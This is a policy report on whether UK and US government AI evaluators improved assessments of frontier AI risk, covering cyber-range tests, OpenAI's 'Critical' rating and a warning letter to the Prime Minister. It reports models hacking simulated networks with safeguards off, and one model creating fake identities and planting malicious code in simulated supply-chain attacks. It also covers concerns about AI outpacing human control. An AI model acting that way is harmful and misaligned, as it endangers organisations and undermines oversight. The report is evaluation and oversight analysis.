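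Training in how to read evidence should transfer fairly well to AI, because many of the questions are the same. An official who has learned to ask for a comparison group will want to know how novices did without the model. As with the evidence in the American cities, a test result is more likely to affect policy if it feeds into something the government already does, such as a scheduled review before procurement, or the kind of pre-agreed trigger Xavier proposes.

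The size of the effect on decisions is much less likely to carry over to frontier AI. The Brazilian session presented several trials with similar results on a policy that cost little and had few opponents. The evidence on frontier AI is thinner, the experts disagree, and restricting a model can cost its developer a great deal of money. The developer will send its own experts to tell policymakers about that cost. The tax letters also worked much the same way two years after the session, whereas a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period.

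A more basic difference is that Hjort and colleagues could call the mayors' beliefs more accurate because they had moved closer to a figure from published trials, while there is no agreed figure for the chance that a given model will help someone start a pandemic. If an official who puts that chance at 1% meets a researcher who puts it at 10% and then moves to 5%, the researcher has persuaded the official but may have made the official's estimate less accurate. A less worried researcher could have moved the same official the other way.

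For this reason, evidence that contact changes minds is less reassuring in AI than for tax letters. It makes the choice of researcher, and that researcher's interests, more important. An office that can arrange only two meetings would do better to see two well-informed people who disagree and ask each what evidence would change their mind.

### How to run a trial on AI

A study could use old AI models to measure how accurate officials' judgement is. The organisers would give officials the evidence available before a model's release and ask them to predict little-publicised results of later, better tests. For example, officials might estimate the chance that a red team would break the model's safeguards within a day. If officials who had met with researchers predicted better than a control group, the contact would have improved their judgement, whether or not it changed how worried they were.

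The number of participants limits what such a trial could show about decisions. A trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 32% to 42%, which was the effect in Brazil on towns whose mayors attended. Even if everyone invited turned up, the total of 720 would exceed the 535 voting members of Congress. If attendance were as low as in Brazil, the trial would need more than 4,000 people. The roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States would be a large enough group, and many of them now vote on AI bills.

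Congress has enough offices for a study to detect larger effects. If the scheme there really raised the share of offices introducing bills with research language by 23 points, about 65 offices in each group would be enough to confirm it. Fellowship programmes could also run a test by drawing lots when several equally suitable offices want the same fellow, then comparing the offices that got fellows with those that did not. At their current size, TechCongress and AAAS together could reach 65 offices in two years if enough offices agreed to random selection.

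## Have technical experts in government improved the assessment of frontier risks?

In the best-documented cases, government experts have made assessments of frontier AI more reliable, but they were rarely the first to warn of a risk. Most of the evidence comes from AISI, which published detailed test results in 2026 and sent the Prime Minister a warning the day before he announced new policies. CAISI published less, and there is little record of who used its work.

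### Four tests of improvement

Government experts can improve an assessment in four ways. They can supply information that officials could not have got elsewhere, and warn them earlier so that they have more time to act. They can also bring the assessment closer to what later turns out to be true, and help officials base their decisions on relevant evidence.

An institute can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Suppose a developer announces in March that its model can break into company networks, and government testers confirm it in June. Their finding provides neither new information nor an early warning, but it makes the assessment more accurate if people had doubted the developer. If ministers then ignore the finding, it hasn't improved any decision. A well-founded decision can turn out badly by chance, so it is better to judge decisions by the evidence behind them than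 by their outcomes.

The best available way to judge AISI's effect is to compare what different people knew, when they knew it and what they did about it, because no one can observe how 2026 would have gone without AISI.

### AISI's hacking tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. The range called The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks that no model could solve before April 2025.

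OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview. According to the summary site gentic.news, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had first published a figure for Mythos about four points higher, perhaps because the set of tasks was different, so the three-point gap between the models doesn't show which was better.

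In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Luck could explain that improvement, since two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, provided better evidence of progress. The new version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it, according to The Decoder.

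AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months. The first time AISI used Zero Energy, two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

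| Results published | Model | Range | Runs solved | Median time and cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not given |
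| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None solved |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's best run of 12, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even a perfect score over 12 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the difference between the two models is far too large to be luck, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

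The test conditions limit what the result means for a real company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the range was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. The result therefore does not indicate whether the models could have avoided detection.

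AISI also misconfigured the test, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do once inside, but much weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

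These tests measure ability, but AISI also studies what models tend to do. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in simulations AISI ran in September, the model created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects in 29.2% of cases. The simulations involved no real systems. The percentage depends heavily on how the testers designed the simulations, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave for ordinary users. But it does show that the behaviour is possible, which a test of skill alone would not.

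### Did the tests help anyone decide?

AISI's April result reached businesses within days. On 15 April, the responsible ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in the letter *AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking work that used to need rare expertise. According to the law firm Wiggin, they relied on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. They could have sent much the same letter based on Anthropic's word, but ministers who repeat a company's claims about the power of its own product may seem to be promoting it.

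The ministers also set out steps for businesses to protect themselves. This was a sensible response to one month's test results, because good security is worth having even if Mythos was less dangerous than AISI thought. It is hard to establish whether businesses followed the advice. Other governments also noticed the evaluation, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

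The NCSC responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day AISI published it. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Its specialists didn't need a translator to explain the result because the NCSC had helped plan the range.

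### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its own models' hacking ability, and "Critical" is the highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

AISI concluded that Zero Energy supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, mainly on the criterion about complete attacks. This conclusion seems right, but the setup error weakens the case a little, because a model that starts with a foothold has not shown that it can carry out the beginning of the attack. A test on a simulated company also can't show that a model would find flaws in many real systems. An outside expert could reasonably accept the rating but treat Zero Energy as only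 part of the evidence for it.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, and had given the model that rating by 2 September. AISI's public result came late, three months after that. AISI may have been more useful in private for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched the model, so officials could have had the result before the launch.

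An independent check is still valuable when the company has already admitted the danger. OpenAI has a reason to understate a model's risk, since a high rating calls for stricter safeguards, and a reason to overstate it, since a dangerous model sounds impressive. AISI has neither incentive, though it depends on OpenAI for access.

The danger to the public also depends on the safeguards that AISI switched off. OpenAI reports that in one of its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI published a score for the same model with its safeguards on, ministers could see how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

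### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about a broader risk. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

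They concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They stated more firmly that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports their warning that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, which is the most difficult form of the evidence dilemma.

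Burnham appeared the next day before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he announced:

- A new Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as its chair.
- A plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
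- Four principles for that agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of people who would misuse it.
- A task for AISI, which would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries.

Burnham read AISI's main conclusion to the committee, including the words "highly uncertain". The press release quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" but leaves out AISI's phrase about uncertainty.

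The response was proportionate to such uncertain evidence. A Cabinet committee costs little and the government can close it if the fear proves exaggerated, whereas banning a type of research would have needed a stronger case. However, the G20 plan may be too slow. G20 leaders will meet in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait until then to act. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling in under five months. At that rate, the length would grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit.

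### The letter, the attack and the phone calls

The letter probably deserves only part of the credit. During the previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date, he had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of their research.

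The attack best explains the measures on cyber security, which Burnham could have taken without a letter about recursive self-improvement. He ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's defences. He also promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would commit the government to considering whether the new rules should cover public services.

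The warning about self-improvement could have come from AISI or the companies, and Burnham's office credited conversations with both. Amodei and Hassabis know more than AISI about what is happening in their laboratories, but they are less likely to volunteer that their safety methods may be inadequate. A prime minister who heard this only from them might also wonder whether they wanted rules that would hold back their rivals, whereas the letter to Burnham came from a source with no product to sell.

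Some of the announcements were probably in preparation before the letter arrived. The G20 presidency was already due, the Liaison Committee questions prime ministers regularly, and officials rarely design a Cabinet committee in one night. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI staff may have influenced these plans in earlier conversations, but there is no public record of them doing so. The letter most likely helped Burnham to explain and justify a decision that was already close. AISI therefore has a good claim to have improved the reasoning behind the decision, though less basis for saying it caused the decision.

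### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known public evaluations before June 2026 were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One, from September 2025, found significant security vulnerabilities in the models. Another, from 1 May 2026, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Office of Senator Budd cites the V4 Pro evaluation as an example of CAISI showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

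This information was useful to businesses because few of them have anyone who could test how a model responds to an attack. Budd says AI researchers, developers and businesses could use the findings to avoid unsafe products.

There is much less evidence that CAISI's evaluations affected which models people chose. Budd used them to support his position that CAISI should keep publishing, but that doesn't show that they changed anyone's choice. Nobody appears to have counted the businesses or federal agencies that rejected a model because of CAISI's findings. CAISI could ask agencies which of its reports they read before buying an AI product and whether the reports changed their decision.

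CAISI also had less of an information advantage than AISI. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so a university could have run similar tests, and CAISI issued its warning after the models were available. Its main contribution was probably a careful comparison by a body with long experience of measurement. Readers had some reason to be cautious about a comparison of American and Chinese products by an American agency, especially one with a mission to defend American technology abroad, but they could check the work where CAISI published its methods.

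CAISI may have done more for accuracy and early warning in its unpublished tests of American models. Officials who saw the results could judge them, but the public can't, and the reported June halt on publishing made that less likely to change.

### Risks that government teams misjudged

AISI's clearest mistake was to underestimate the pace of progress. It expected Zero Energy to challenge models for some time, but they solved it immediately. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times in a year. A doubling time of five months implies about 5.3 times. In the letter, AISI reported that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

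Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. Several errors in the same direction suggest that its forecasting method was too cautious. To its credit, AISI was open about this, and ministers should allow for similar errors when they read its next forecast.

Government agencies may also have issued one warning a little early. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries including Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, by 22 September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of security updates. On 3 November the head of the NCSC still said an unprecedented rise was to come, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber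 chief*.

Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. By the end of November, Burnham had told MPs that there had been more such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The June warning looked exaggerated for most of the summer and then came roughly true. The dates suggest that the NCSC recognised the rise some weeks after it began. Part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but outsiders can't tell how much without the underlying numbers.

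AISI's hardest ranges do not measure attacks of this kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency blamed the rise largely on widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. When companies' models reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most of them also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A government that looked only at the most capable models would have been well informed about future attacks but less prepared for the ones that occurred in November.

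The delay before open models catch up with the leading closed ones therefore matters to ministers. It is roughly the time defenders have before criminals can use a new skill without any company's safeguards. If ministers assumed a six-month delay, they would expect an ability that AISI measured in November 2026 to reach criminals around May 2027. If the delay were actually three months, criminals would have it around February, and defenders would have half the expected time to prepare.

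Some gaps had nothing to do with AISI's judgement. AISI couldn't test the model that Anthropic withheld in September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that MPs raised this case with Burnham. AISI was also slow to share its knowledge with Parliament. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. On AISI's February estimate, a model's hacking ability can grow by about a third in that time.

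### Forecasts that outsiders can check

The NCSC has made one testable prediction. Its *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If no such attack has happened by late 2028, the forecast will have been wrong.

The main conclusion of AISI's letter, that AI "could" outpace human control, is much harder to check because it comes with no date, probability or measure of control. The caution is understandable in a letter about an unprecedented risk, but it makes the warning consistent with almost any outcome.

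AISI could make its accuracy easier to judge by recording probabilities. A common way to score them, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose one AISI researcher had given a 20% chance that a model would solve Zero Energy in its first month of use, and another had given 70%. The first would score 0.64 and the second 0.09. One forecast proves little, but after 50 of them AISI would know whose judgement to trust and whether its staff were still too cautious. It could keep sensitive forecasts secret until they were out of date.

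### What others would have found anyway

Companies and private evaluators supplied much of the same information about hacking, sometimes first. Anthropic announced that Mythos was dangerous before AISI published its test. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" three months before the Zero Energy result.

The private evaluator Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra in September, partly on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of its easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of its hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category. These results already showed in September that hacking ability had risen sharply. They are more direct evidence than Zero Energy of whether the model can find flaws in real systems, and they are less dramatic than a perfect score.

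Independent researchers can also check a company's claims without access to its model. Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Mythos after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks but had launched without leading to a catastrophe. A review like this depends on published test results, and a government institute can publish results that the developer didn't write.

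A private firm could have afforded to run Zero Energy, since 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price. The bigger obstacles were the five months of design work, access to an unreleased model without its safeguards, and advice from the NCSC, which sees real attacks. With a developer's help, Irregular or METR could match the design work and the model access. The NCSC's knowledge would be harder to replace, particularly where it is classified.

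Outside evaluators would also have found it harder to get their findings used. Irregular's figures were available for weeks without prompting the kind of official advice that followed Zero Energy on the day of publication. The comparison isn't exact because the two results differed, but the NCSC already knew AISI's range and had reason to trust it.

The largest unknown is what AISI and CAISI told officials in private. If AISI warned ministers about Mythos or Astra before the companies' own announcements, it gave earlier warning than the public record suggests. A year after each model's release, the two institutes could publish the date they first reported a serious risk to their governments. The dates alone would not help an attacker, and anyone could compare them with the companies' announcement dates.
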